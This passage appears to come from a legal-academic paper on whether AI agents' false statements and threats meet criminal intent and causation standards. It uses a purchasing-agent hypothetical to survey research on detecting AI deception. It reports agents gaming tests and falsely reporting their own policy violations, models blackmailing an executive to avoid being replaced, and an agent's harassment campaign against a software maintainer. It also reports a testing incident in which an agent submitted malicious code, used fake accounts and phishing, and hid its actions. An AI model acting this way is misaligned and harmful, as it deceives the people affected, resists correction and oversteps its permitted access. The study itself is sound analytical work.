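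The purchasing agent's case is ambiguous in similar ways. The agent may be trying to get these parts, to get any parts that fit, or to mark its task as complete, and the supplier may use an agent of its own that responds strategically. But criminal law seldom needs a full account of someone's goals. A jury does not have to decide whether a thief wanted money or status. For theft by false pretense, it is enough that the agent meant the supplier to believe the statement and hand over the goods. The evaluator can therefore compare a few specific explanations without identifying the agent's ultimate goal. Rajcic and Søgaard's argument is a bigger problem for anyone trying to discover an agent's unknown goals.

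### Lying out of habit

An agent might also lie without planning. Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and receive rewards. Some of these systems, called model-free agents, never learn to predict the consequences of their actions. They learn which action tends to earn rewards in each situation, and then take that action.

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that model-free reinforcement learning agents can have intentions. It compares these agents to people acting on "System 1", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, automatic thinking. Philosophers generally accept that people can act intentionally out of habit, as an experienced driver does when changing gear. The law excuses automatism, such as acts committed while asleep, but Ashton and Franklin doubt that automatism resembles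 ordinary fast thinking.

Intent is hard to define for a model-free agent because intending a result usually involves believing that the action might cause it, and the agent has no such beliefs. One proposed alternative is a test by the legal philosopher Antony Duff, under which people intend the effects whose absence would make their action a failure in their own eyes. Many reinforcement learning agents estimate how much reward they can expect from each situation, so an evaluator could check whether that estimate drops, something like disappointment, when an effect does not occur.

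Suppose a purchasing agent practiced on thousands of simulated orders, in which writing "we have paid" got the parts sooner, and it now writes this automatically. A supplier replies that it will wait for its bank to confirm. If the agent's estimate of future reward falls and it tries something else, being believed was part of what made the message a success. If its estimate stays the same and it moves on to the next order, the message looks more like a meaningless formula.

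Rerunning the test with the belief guaranteed could fail here, because an agent acting out of habit may write "we have paid" even when it doesn't need to. Ashton and Franklin conclude that one can call a model-free agent's behavior intentional only when considering it together with the environment that trained it. An evaluator would want to know whether the lie earned rewards in training because suppliers believed it, or only because a scoring program scored confident messages highly.

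This seems right as an explanation of the habit, but it fits poorly with Ashton's own requirement that an agent must have intended the result when it acted. Training records are good evidence of why an agent acquired a habit, but they don't prove that the habit still serves the same purpose. Most purchasing agents would run on language models, which can plan in words as well as act automatically, so both tests may be necessary.

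### Scoring the agent as a whole

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose measuring how far a system behaves like an intentional actor in general. Evaluators would score it from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

- purpose, or having a stable objective
- foresight, or anticipating consequences
- volition, or starting actions without being prompted
- temporal commitment, or keeping to a plan over time and through interruptions
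- coherence, or choosing means that fit its ends

The average determines which of five levels a system falls into, from level 0 (below 1) to level 4 (3.6 or more). Chiappetta and Mahari imagine a system that drafts and revises commercial contracts with little supervision. They score it at about 3.0, the bottom of level 3, and recommend that a lawyer approve its key clauses. Developers could also deliberately lower a system's score, for instance by limiting its memory so that it can't pursue a plan for long.

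This could help a company decide how closely to supervise its purchasing agent, but it cannot show whether a particular email was a lie, because an agent at level 4 can make an honest mistake about a payment and an agent at level 1 can deceive a supplier. Averaging also hides gaps that matter in criminal law. A system with no foresight but full marks on everything else would average 3.2 and reach level 3, even though an agent that cannot foresee a result cannot intend it.

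Chiappetta and Mahari say nobody has yet validated their proposed framework. They don't know whether human scorers would agree with one another, and they warn that a system could behave differently during an evaluation.

### What would settle the matter

The experiments on GPT-4 could not show how accurate the test is, because nobody knew GPT-4's real reasons in advance. A better experiment would use agents whose reasons the researchers had instilled. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports a simple version of this. The researchers trained an open-source model to have a known attitude to risk, and their method then recovered that attitude from choices the model had not seen in training.

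To test for intent, researchers could train one group of purchasing agents to lie to suppliers about payment in order to get parts. They could train a second group to write "we have paid" as a stock phrase, without regard to its meaning, and give a third group a faulty screen that shows unpaid bills as paid. All three groups would send false messages equally often. Evaluators who did not know which group each agent belonged to would then have to sort them, using reruns in which the supplier would believe it had been paid whatever the agent wrote.

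The interpretivists would have a test good enough for a behavioral specification if the evaluators sorted nearly all the agents correctly, even with different wording, different deadlines and unfamiliar kinds of work. But if the results changed whenever someone rephrased the scenario, as they did with C-4, an evaluator could not rely on reruns to tell a lie from a mistake.

Realists would also want the agents' internal states to support the same classification. The most difficult outcome would be agents that behaved exactly like deceivers but had no detectable representation of what the supplier believed. Realists and interpretivists would then disagree about whether these agents had committed theft under the crime-if-human test, and legislators or developers would have to choose between the two views.

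## What an agent knew and what it caused

Rerunning an agent in altered scenarios can help show what a lie was for, but an evaluator first has to know that the agent lied. An agent that trusts a faulty payment screen wants the supplier to believe that the money has gone out, just as a liar would, but it doesn't know that the payment failed. According to research that Ashton and Franklin cite, ordinary people think deception has three parts: a false statement, knowledge that it is false, and an intent to make the listener believe it. The same research found that people are comfortable calling algorithms deceptive.

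Theft by false pretense also requires that the supplier relied on the agent's message, so an evaluator needs evidence of how the message affected the supplier as well as what the agent knew.

### Errors, unchecked claims and lies

Criminal law's levels of mental state fit false messages fairly well.

| Why the agent wrongly wrote "we have paid" | Closest mental state | Evidence that would settle it |
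|---|---|---|
| A screen confirmed the payment, and the bank rejected it later | None | The agent could see the confirmation and no failure notice |
| It misread a clear failure notice | Negligence | Similar agents read the notice correctly, and this one went on to plan as if it had paid |
| It knew that payments sometimes fail and did not check | Recklessness | It had a quick way to check, and it treated the payment as uncertain elsewhere |
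| It treated the payment as failed | Knowledge | It scheduled a second attempt or told its principal about the failure |

Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, so an agent that never considered the possibility of failure was negligent at most. Negligence is never enough for theft by false pretense, and a reckless statement is enough only if the agent also meant to deceive.

A list of an agent's false statements does not show what the agent knew when it made each one. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), on papers written by AI research agents, cites an analysis of 114 integrity failures. Most were claims of work that the agents had never done or numbers that contradicted their recorded evidence. An agent can easily miscopy a number. An invented experiment is harder to explain as an accident, although an agent might describe one without checking whether it had run it.

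Older tests of honesty often measured accuracy instead, so a model could score better just by knowing more. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. A model is inaccurate if its belief is false, and it lies if it contradicts its own belief to make someone accept the statement.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) leaves out intent and looks for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model itself believes to be false. A knowing falsehood can be true. Suppose an agent thinks a payment to a supplier failed but tells the supplier that it went through, and the bank has meanwhile retried it successfully. The agent was dishonest, but its statement was accurate. This is therefore not theft by false pretense, though it may be an attempt.

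Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three grounds for saying that a model believes a claim: the text it was given contains clear evidence for the claim, the model states the claim when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or the model went through training that it could not have passed without learning the claim.

### Information the agent had

The easiest evidence to collect is a record of what the agent had read. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, built pairs of simulated office tasks that differ in one fact, such as a line in a policy, which decides whether the agent may take a certain action. They call a violation "informed" if the agent had read that fact before acting. The four models they tested broke the rule in 2% to 13% of episodes after reading it. Depending on the model, the agent then falsely reported 5% to 71% of its informed violations.

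Some agents took the forbidden action and then asked for permission as if they had not yet done so. When the answer was no, they reported that they had been unable to complete the task. Across 1,081 informed violations, 70% of reports were false after a late request, compared with 8% otherwise. Forgetting explains little of this false reporting. Inserting an accurate log of the agent's actions just before the report reduced the rate of lying after late requests only from 80% to 71%.

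Fayyazi and colleagues also examined 894 actions by four older models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a customer service test. In 26% of the 227 actions that broke the company's policy, the agent first told the customer something false that made the action look permitted, such as that a booking was less than 24 hours old. It never did so before the 667 permitted actions. The researchers conclude that the agents made up the authorization. But honest mistakes would produce the same pattern, because an agent that misread a booking's date would also state the wrong date and then break the policy. An evaluator could tell these explanations apart by checking whether the agent reads the same date correctly when no action depends on it.

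A fact can also be in an agent's context without affecting the agent, especially if it is on page 300 of a long document. This excuse is weaker when the agent recently wrote the fact itself. *Trilemma* (2026) put agents in the roles of employees. One agent announced that it had already sent a colleague its reason for a decision, but a minute earlier it had written in a private message that it would not go into its reasons. Adding a sentence that asked for honesty did not resolve the conflict between the employee's goal and the truth.

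Omissions are weaker evidence than false statements. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents' reports on their work mentioned only about one action in eleven, regardless of how the session had gone. An agent that leaves out a failed payment may just be leaving out most of its actions, as usual. The omission becomes suspicious if the agent regularly reports successful payments.

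### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they act. If a purchasing agent writes that the payment failed but the supplier will ship if told that it went through, little more is needed to show that the agent knew the payment had failed.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models 20 small programming tasks. Each task had one test that contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass every test. Two Claude models never cheated. The other three, GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek, cheated in 65% to 86% of episodes. These three recognized the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of episodes but clearly disclosed it in only 27%.

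An agent could know about the conflict without knowing that cheating was wrong. The instructions said to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence giving the specification priority, no agent cheated in 280 further episodes. Some of the models may therefore have misinterpreted ambiguous instructions rather than deliberately broken a rule. There is much stronger evidence that they noticed a conflict and usually failed to disclose it clearly.

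Written reasoning is called faithful if it mentions what influenced the answer. Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, selecting the cases where the hint changes the answer, and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), one hint was a black square beside the supposedly correct option. Reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before answering, mentioned the square in 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 3% for the best ordinary model.

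In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a much larger test, with 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint's influence in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. An earlier test had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The results also depend on the method of counting, as three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

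A model's final answer usually reveals less than its reasoning. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the reasoning mentioned a hint that the answer left out. In 11.8%, neither mentioned the hint.

These studies test whether a model discloses why it gave an answer. The knowledge element of a crime requires only that the agent took in the relevant fact. If an agent writes "the notice says the payment failed" and then tells the supplier something else, what it wrote is good evidence of knowledge, even if it never explains the difference.

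An agent's reasoning is harder to interpret when it doesn't mention the failed payment. Suppose an evaluator has 200 false messages, 100 of them lies and 100 honest errors, and that honest agents never write that the payment failed. If lying agents mention the failure in their reasoning 90% of the time, 10 lies and all 100 errors come without a mention, so a message without one has a 9% chance of being a lie. If lying agents mention it only 40% of the time, the chance is 38%. The rates for hints may not carry over to payments, but the example shows how much the chance of a lie depends on the particular model.

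Training can make it even harder to infer what an agent knew from what its reasoning leaves out. Young cites an experiment in which models learned to exploit hints for reward and mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. The best evidence that an agent didn't know a fact missing from its reasoning would be a set of known lies by the same agent in which its reasoning nearly always mentioned the truth.

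### Answers to later questions

An evaluator can also ask the agent what it believes, either in a separate, neutral conversation or right after the suspicious statement.

MASK uses the neutral method. Ren and colleagues wrote 1,500 scenarios that put a model under pressure to say something false, then asked the model about the same fact three times without pressure. For yes-or-no facts, they added two related questions. If the answers were inconsistent, they recorded the model as having no belief and did not count its statement as a lie. Among ten leading models of early 2025, lying rates ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across a wider set, models trained with more computing power were more accurate but not more honest. The automated scores agreed with human labels in 86.4% of 150 sampled cases.

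For a payment, the evaluator could give ten fresh copies of the agent the same log and ask each whether the payment had gone through. If all ten say no, the log was clear enough for the agent to understand. This doesn't quite prove that the original agent had noticed the failure when it wrote to the supplier, because a direct question draws attention to the failure.

Asking about the statement afterwards has the opposite weakness. Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether its earlier answer had been truthful. Its replies agreed with the researchers' labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. But a model that rereads the conversation can work out that its statement was false even if it was an honest mistake. An evaluator should include known honest errors and count how often the agent wrongly confesses to lying about them.

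Developers can also train models to admit misbehavior. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a method in which the model writes a second output, a "confession" about whether it followed its instructions. The developer rewards the confession only for honesty, so admitting to a violation doesn't lower that reward. In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, OpenAI reports that the model misbehaved and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time. If that is a share of all cases, the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

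Asking a model in advance what it would do is even less reliable. GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut in Ozer and Nti's hypothetical dilemmas but cheated in 86% of their programming episodes.

### Measurements of internal states

Even if all of a model's output is deceptive, the model may still represent the truth internally. Researchers look for such representations with probes, small programs that learn to recognize patterns in the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

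In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors for the UK government's AI Security Institute. Two were probes, one used a model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions, and one was a second AI model that read the first one's reasoning. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. When prompts told models to lie, the probes and the unrelated questions scored between 0.81 and 0.85. Those three detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65 on models that had learned a secret in training and denied it.

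The model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. They conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results with larger probes and about 153,000 training examples. They tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The chance that a probe scored a random lie higher than a random honest statement was above 90% for five models, 81% and 83% for two, and 63% for the last, which was trained to do badly at mathematics. That model may not have believed it had the goal when asked. Once the conversation included an example of the hidden behavior, the figure rose to 93%.

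A simple measure of how strongly each model leaned toward "yes" or "no" when asked whether it had been truthful did about as well as the probes, with a median of 91.3% against 90.8% for one of the best probes.

One of the eight models steered business customers toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denied doing so, but it behaved normally with users of the free service. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to business customers but only 2% of its denials to free users, although the model had the same built-in goal in both cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, and that this persona may not "believe" it has the goal.

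Criminal courts ask what a person knew at the time. Someone who learned a fact years ago and has since forgotten it does not lie by denying it. An evaluator should likewise ask what the agent represented as true when it wrote the message, not whether the information was stored in the model.

Probes would be most useful on messages that are already known to be false. Suppose 100,000 messages to suppliers include 500 honest errors and 20 lies, and a probe catches 94% of lies while wrongly flagging 2% of everything else. The probe would flag about 19 lies and ten honest errors if it checked only the 520 false messages. Checking all 100,000 would flag the same 19 lies, along with about 2,000 honest messages.

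Internal evidence also helps when an agent has a reason to be careful about what it writes. Fayyazi and colleagues told agents to keep permissions out of their reasoning, which a monitor would read. Their internal measurements ranked reports that turned out false above honest ones 88% of the time, compared with 65% for a monitor that read the reasoning.

All these scores assume that the researchers labeled the lies correctly. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that anyone can yet do this reliably for serious deception. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to make its owner believe it needs to go out, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model trained to say that the sky is green may be lying, may have come to believe it, or may be repeating a phrase. Cooney and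 colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said.

A probe would be convincing evidence of knowledge if it could distinguish trained liars from agents with a faulty screen or a stock phrase on new tasks. It should also work after a developer had trained the agent to evade it. Cooney and colleagues did not test this and regard it as an important next step.

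### When the agent suspects a test

Evaluators usually invent the supplier, and a capable agent may notice that it isn't real. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked several Google models whether the MASK scenarios looked like instructions they would receive in ordinary use. Larger and newer models generally rated most of them unconvincing. When asked who had probably written the scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher or a machine learning engineer. It rarely gave that answer for instructions from real businesses.

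In one scenario, the model guards a secret facility under the White House and has to tell the president whether it has been breached. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing its rigid posture and unwavering eyes before assuring the president that all was well. MASK would count this as a lie. But an actor who says something false on stage deceives nobody, and it is unclear whether Gemini was trying to deceive anyone either.

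An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can distort the result in either direction. An agent that thinks the supplier is fictional may lie more freely than it would to a real one, which makes it look worse than it is. It may also be more honest than usual if it thinks an examiner is watching, which makes it look better than it is. Asking the agent whether a scenario is realistic can itself raise the suspicion, so an evaluator should ask only after the agent has acted.

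Suspicion also affects the mental element. If the agent believes no supplier exists, it cannot intend to deceive one. The belief may be wrong, because a test with live internet access can reach real people, as in the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 incident. A mistaken belief might remove the intent to deceive, but an agent that had good reason to doubt it and carried on could still be reckless.

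To measure the effect of suspicion, an evaluator could take records from real purchases, change only the names, and compare how often the agent lies there and in an obviously artificial version. If the rates match, suspicion probably isn't causing the result. If they differ, the realistic version deserves more weight, though the agent may recognize even a good imitation.

### Whether the lie caused the loss

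Criminal law divides causation into two parts. An act is a but-for cause of a result if the result would not have happened without it. It is also a proximate cause, sometimes called a legal cause, if its connection to the result is close enough for the law to hold the person responsible.

Suppose the supplier believes the email and sends a truck, and the driver is hurt in a crash on the way. The lie is a but-for cause of both the injury and the loss of the goods, since the supplier would not have sent the truck if the email had been honest. But it is the proximate cause only of the loss, which was a likely result of lying about payment, whereas the crash was unrelated to payment.

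The but-for test fails when two causes are each sufficient. Suppose the supplier's bank also wrongly reports that the money has arrived, and either message would have persuaded the supplier by itself. The supplier would still have shipped the goods if only one of the messages had been sent, so neither is a but-for cause. In such cases, courts often ask whether each cause was a substantial factor. California's rule for false pretense is similar, because the lie can be one important reason among several.

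A court can only infer what would have happened without the lie, but an evaluator with a simulated supplier can test it by running the scenario again with an honest email. Suppose the supplier ships in 90 of 100 runs after the false email and in 30 of 100 after an honest one. If the lie never prevents a shipment that an honest email would have produced, then about 60 of the 90 shipments, or two-thirds, would not have happened without it.

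But that figure describes the simulated supplier, which its designer could have made trusting or wary. An agent that tells the same 20 lies might obtain goods 18 times from a trusting supplier and twice from a wary one, and would be no more honest in the second test. The same problem affects extortion. If a language model playing the supplier writes that it is terrified and will ship at once, the evaluator learns only that the model produces such a reply to a threat.

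Theft by false pretense requires a real loss of property, and a simulated supplier has no real goods to hand over. Someone who thinks agents have functional mental states might argue that the supplier could have them too, including something like a belief that it has been paid, but that belief would not make the loss of property real.

A real incident leaves better evidence of what a lie caused. Investigators can ask the supplier's clerk why the goods were shipped, and check whether the company ships to other customers before they pay. To find out how often such lies work, researchers could recruit purchasing and sales staff, randomly show them honest or false messages, and record who agrees to ship. The experiment would not be a crime either, but it would measure how people respond instead of how a designer expects them to.

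### Scoring the attempt

An evaluator can avoid the problem by scoring the attempt. In American law, an attempt generally requires intent to commit the crime and a substantial or direct step toward it, but the crime does not have to succeed. The Model Penal Code also judges defendants by what they believed the facts to be, so a pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket is guilty of attempted theft. An agent that lies to a simulated supplier it believes to be real is in much the same position.

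The step would be sending the false message for false pretense and sending the threat for extortion, as in California's separate crime of extortion by threatening letter. A test can therefore stop when the agent sends the message, and the supplier's reply no longer affects the score.

The mental element matters more when an evaluator scores attempts. A person can commit manslaughter through recklessness, but in most American states recklessness is not enough for attempted manslaughter, because an attempt requires intent. If an evaluator required neither the result nor the mental element, all that would remain of theft by false pretense is an untrue email. It also matters more whether the agent suspected that the supplier was fictional. If it was sure of this, then on the facts as it believed them, it was not trying to steal anything.

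An attempt score is a poor measure of harm, because an agent whose lies would fool nobody can attempt theft as often as one whose lies nearly always succeed. A developer that also wants to estimate losses needs to know how often the agent's lies would fool real people, and should report that figure separately.

### When several agents share one crime

Companies increasingly split work among several agents, and the elements of a crime may be split with it. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) describes two ways groups of agents could break the law. In the first, people design the group for crime. One agent might search social media for vulnerable people, another befriend them, a third obtain their passwords and a fourth move the money. The designer knows the whole plan, so dividing the tasks creates little legal difficulty.

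In the other case, the crime emerges without a plan. Pricing programs, for example, have learned to keep prices high together without being told to collude. Campedelli points out that the agents' designers are then responsible only indirectly, if at all.

The supplier case could happen this way if three agents did the purchasing.

| Agent | What it does | Part of the crime it holds |
|---|---|---|
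| Payments agent | Reads the failure notice and files it, but never writes to suppliers | Knowledge that the payment failed |
| Scheduling agent | Needs the parts by Friday and asks for a message that will get them shipped | The aim of obtaining the goods |
| Messaging agent | Sees the status "payment submitted" and writes "we have paid" | The false statement |

The supplier ships and loses $40,000 of goods. A single human buyer who had read the notice, wanted the parts and written the email would probably be guilty of theft. Here, no single agent both read the notice and wrote the email, and nobody arranged for the work to be divided that way. If one of the agents had divided it to keep the others ignorant, it would resemble an agent that hires unsuspecting people for errands, and its plan would satisfy the mental element of theft.

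Courts faced the same problem with companies long before AI. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told jurors that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, so if one employee knew part of the reporting rule and another knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. This doctrine, called collective knowledge, prevents a company from escaping liability by dividing information among its staff.

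Other courts have been wary of adding together what different employees knew. In a 2010 case about the contractor Science Applications International Corporation, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to let a jury combine the innocent knowledge of several employees into guilty knowledge under a civil fraud statute.

Under the doctrine, the three agents as a group would have known that the payment had failed, but this would not establish an intent to deceive. The scheduling agent was trying to get the supplier to ship, and the messaging agent was trying to get it to believe a statement that seemed true. Combining these aims with the payments agent's knowledge would attribute to the group an intent to deceive that no agent had. Pooling knowledge therefore seems reasonable for deciding whether the system was negligent, or whether its developer should have connected the agents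 better, but not for calling the email a lie.

An evaluator can check this by passing the failure notice to the messaging agent and running the case again. If the agent now tells the supplier the truth, the earlier message came from a failure of communication. If it still writes "we have paid", it is willing to lie when it has the facts, although that does not prove it lied the first time.

The payments agent needs a separate check, because it may have had a reason to withhold the notice. If it forwards failure notices in a quiet week but withholds them near a deadline, its silence looks deliberate. The developer's training records might also show that the whole group was rewarded for early deliveries, which could have taught the payments agent to keep quiet without any agent planning it.

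Such checks become difficult in large groups. Campedelli calls these groups "two-layered black boxes", because both the agents and their interactions are opaque. Agents also react to one another, so changing one can alter what all the others do. Trying every combination of original agents and honest replacements takes eight versions of the case with three agents, and more than a million with 20. That is too many to run, so the best evidence will usually be a complete record of the agents' messages, which shows where the news of the failed payment stopped.

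## What tests and incidents show about agents

Researchers have given agents office work that they could do lawfully or unlawfully, and in 2026 agents attacked real organizations during security tests. It is usually clear what the agent did in these cases, but harder to establish what it knew and intended. Few of the cases involve theft or extortion.

### Ordinary requests

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 600 ordinary requests, 100 in each of six areas: data protection, scientific misconduct, copyright, competition, discrimination and consumer protection. No user asked for anything illegal, but the agent could carry out each request lawfully or unlawfully. A program compared what the agent entered into its tools with a list of unlawful entries, each backed by a citation to European Union law.

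The researchers ran each request ten times on seven models. The share of lawful runs ranged from 38.1% for Qwen3 14B to 55.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-4.1 at 49.5%. The paper's text gives the gap between the best and worst models as 27.4 percentage points, but its results table shows 17.2. Even the best and worst models' margins of error overlap slightly, so the ranking means little. Among the three Qwen models, the smallest had the highest share of lawful runs.

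Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash the relevant legal text and instructing it to comply made almost no difference, so the model's main problem was probably not a lack of legal knowledge. The program did not check whether the agent had noticed the facts that made an action unlawful, such as a customer's refusal of consent.

EU-Agent-Bench provides evidence of conduct only, and most of that conduct would not be a crime because the rules it tests are mainly regulatory or civil. The scores also exclude runs in which the agent never used the necessary tool, about 70% of runs in the worst category. All seven models tested date from 2025.

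*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) came closer to showing why agents break a rule. Eleven models had to choose a picture for a website, an item of merchandise or an investor presentation. The options were 100 public-domain photographs and 100 similar copyrighted ones, and only a notice attached to each file showed which was which. The agents could always open the notice, and a suitable lawful picture was always available.

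An agent choosing at random would pick a protected picture about half the time. Given a neutral request, the models picked one in about 38% to 50% of runs, and people without legal training picked one in 36% of equivalent tasks. When the request mentioned respecting copyright, the people's rate fell to between 0% and 7%, but the models' rate fell only to between 10% and 25%.

These people are real examples of the hypothetical human in the same-information reading of the statutes. Their mistakes suggest that failing to check a picture is ordinary carelessness, not the gross departure from normal behavior that criminal negligence requires. The agents' conduct isn't lawful just because people made the same mistakes.

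Hui and colleagues also read the reasoning behind 100 violations by three of the models.

| What the agent did | Share of violations | Closest mental state |
|---|---|---|
| Never opened the copyright notice | About 45% | Negligence at most, or recklessness if it realized that the picture might be protected |
| Opened the notice, then assumed that the user already had the rights or lost track of which pictures were protected | About 25% | Honest mistake or negligence |
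| Recognized the legal risk and put the user's wishes first | About 10% | Recklessness or knowledge |
| Made some other error, such as inventing a file name | About 20% | Unclear |

In the United States, a copyright owner can sue without proving fault, but infringement is a crime only if it is willful. About one violation in ten comes close to criminal infringement, based on this exploratory evidence.

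When told not to worry about licenses, open-weight models chose protected pictures more often than after the neutral request, as people did, but every proprietary model chose them less often. Claude Opus 4.5's rate on the website task, for example, fell from 38.3% to 19.6%. Hui and colleagues suggest that mentioning licenses, even dismissively, may have acted as a reminder of the law for the proprietary models.

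### Pressure from a superior

*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when a rule gets in the way of finishing a job. Its benchmark, MAC-Bench, turns 847 rules from privacy laws, the EU's AI Act and computer security standards into 4,128 scenarios with simulated databases and files. For instance, an agent might have to produce a salary report while a message from the chief executive demands it immediately.

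Under combined pressure from authority and urgency, 12 models completed 81.5% to 98.2% of their tasks but scored 18.2% to 52.1% for compliance. The compliance score weights broken rules by severity, so it is not the share of runs without a violation. Six models also took the test without pressure, and all scored at least 94%. An appeal to authority alone lowered their scores by an average of 48.8 percentage points, compared with 38.4 for vague instructions, 34.7 for urgency and 28.8 for appeals to sympathy.

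Ignorance of the rules can't easily explain the drop, because every agent's instructions included the same summary of its legal duties, and each agent obeyed nearly all of them when nobody pressured it. This is better evidence about the mental element than EU-Agent-Bench provides, but it leaves open whether the agents thought a chief executive could waive the rules. An employee who honestly believed she had permission to copy a database might lack the intent that a crime of unauthorized access requires, but if she knew the order was unlawful and obeyed it, she would have no defense, since an order is not duress.

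Zhao and colleagues call the difference between success and compliance the "Machiavellian Gap" and describe agents as breaking rules strategically. The gap would be just as large if the agents had hurried and overlooked the rules.

The same doubt applies to their comparison of ways to organize agents. GPT-4o scored 72.1% for compliance when it worked alone, but 38.5% in a hierarchy of agents. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent attends only to its own subtask. Alternatively, the agent that took the forbidden step may never have received the information that made it forbidden, as in the three-agent version of the supplier case.

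### Insider trading and blackmail

A 2023 demonstration by the safety organization Apollo Research came closer to a serious crime. Apollo told GPT-4 that it managed investments for a struggling fictional firm whose manager wanted better results. A colleague then tipped it off about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had been warned that management disapproved of insider trading, but in most runs it bought the shares anyway. It usually told the manager that it had relied on public information.

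The false explanation is the best evidence of knowledge because it left out the fact that made the trade improper. But trading on a tip is not always a crime in the United States. Prosecutors generally must prove that the insider who leaked the information breached a duty for personal benefit, and that the trader knew this. The demonstration was not designed to establish either point. Researchers later reused the scenario to test lie detectors, and other teams built similar tests for newer models.

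The best known of these is Anthropic's blackmail study from June 2025. Each of 16 models controlled an email account at a fictional company and learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. No model was told to threaten anyone, but Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

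The agent threatened to expose a disgrace, which is the act extortion requires, and the wording of its emails made the purpose of the threat obvious. California's definition also requires trying to obtain something of value, and getting the executive to cancel a decision may not qualify. The Model Penal Code's separate offense of criminal coercion fits better, because it covers threats that restrict another person's freedom of action. The executive was fictional and gave up nothing, so the test shows at most an attempt.

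The agent also had to believe he was real. In one variant, Claude Opus 4 first considered whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded it was a test. The difference makes it hard to dismiss the blackmail as playacting, although a model's stated conclusion is imperfect evidence of what it believes.

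Anthropic has since reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onward never blackmail anyone in this test. Some of the improvement may be specific to this scenario, which is now famous. In summer 2026, Anthropic tested models from six developers in new simulations, which it described as a deliberate search for misbehavior under controlled conditions (Anthropic 2026). Such a search can show that a behavior is possible, but not how common it is in ordinary use.

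Anthropic also cites a real case in which an autonomous agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting program, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published an article attacking him personally to pressure him into reversing the decision. This looks like coercion, but both extortion and criminal coercion require a threat, and the agent published the material instead of threatening to publish it. To apply either category, an evaluator would have to find a threat in the article, such as a hint that more would follow.

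### The attack on a software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of seven models by asking agents to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that nine of these were among the 43 runs that used Claude Mythos 5. The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

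In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the exercise. It created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, and The Record reports that it also sent phishing emails to real developers. A student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent then tried to discredit the student from another fake account and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

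The fake accounts were false representations to a real person, but the agent used them to seek his approval for a code change, not to obtain property, so this was not theft by false pretense. It was closer to an attempted computer crime, and an attempt requires intent. Under California's SB 53, though, a similar attack that caused a catastrophe could count as a cyberattack regardless of the agent's intent.

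Mythos 5's hiding of evidence is weaker proof that it knew its actions were not allowed than the same behavior would usually be in a human defendant. People seldom conceal what they think they are allowed to do, but a player in a hacking exercise also has reason to hide from a simulated opponent. Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", and AISI could not say when, or whether, it understood that they were real.

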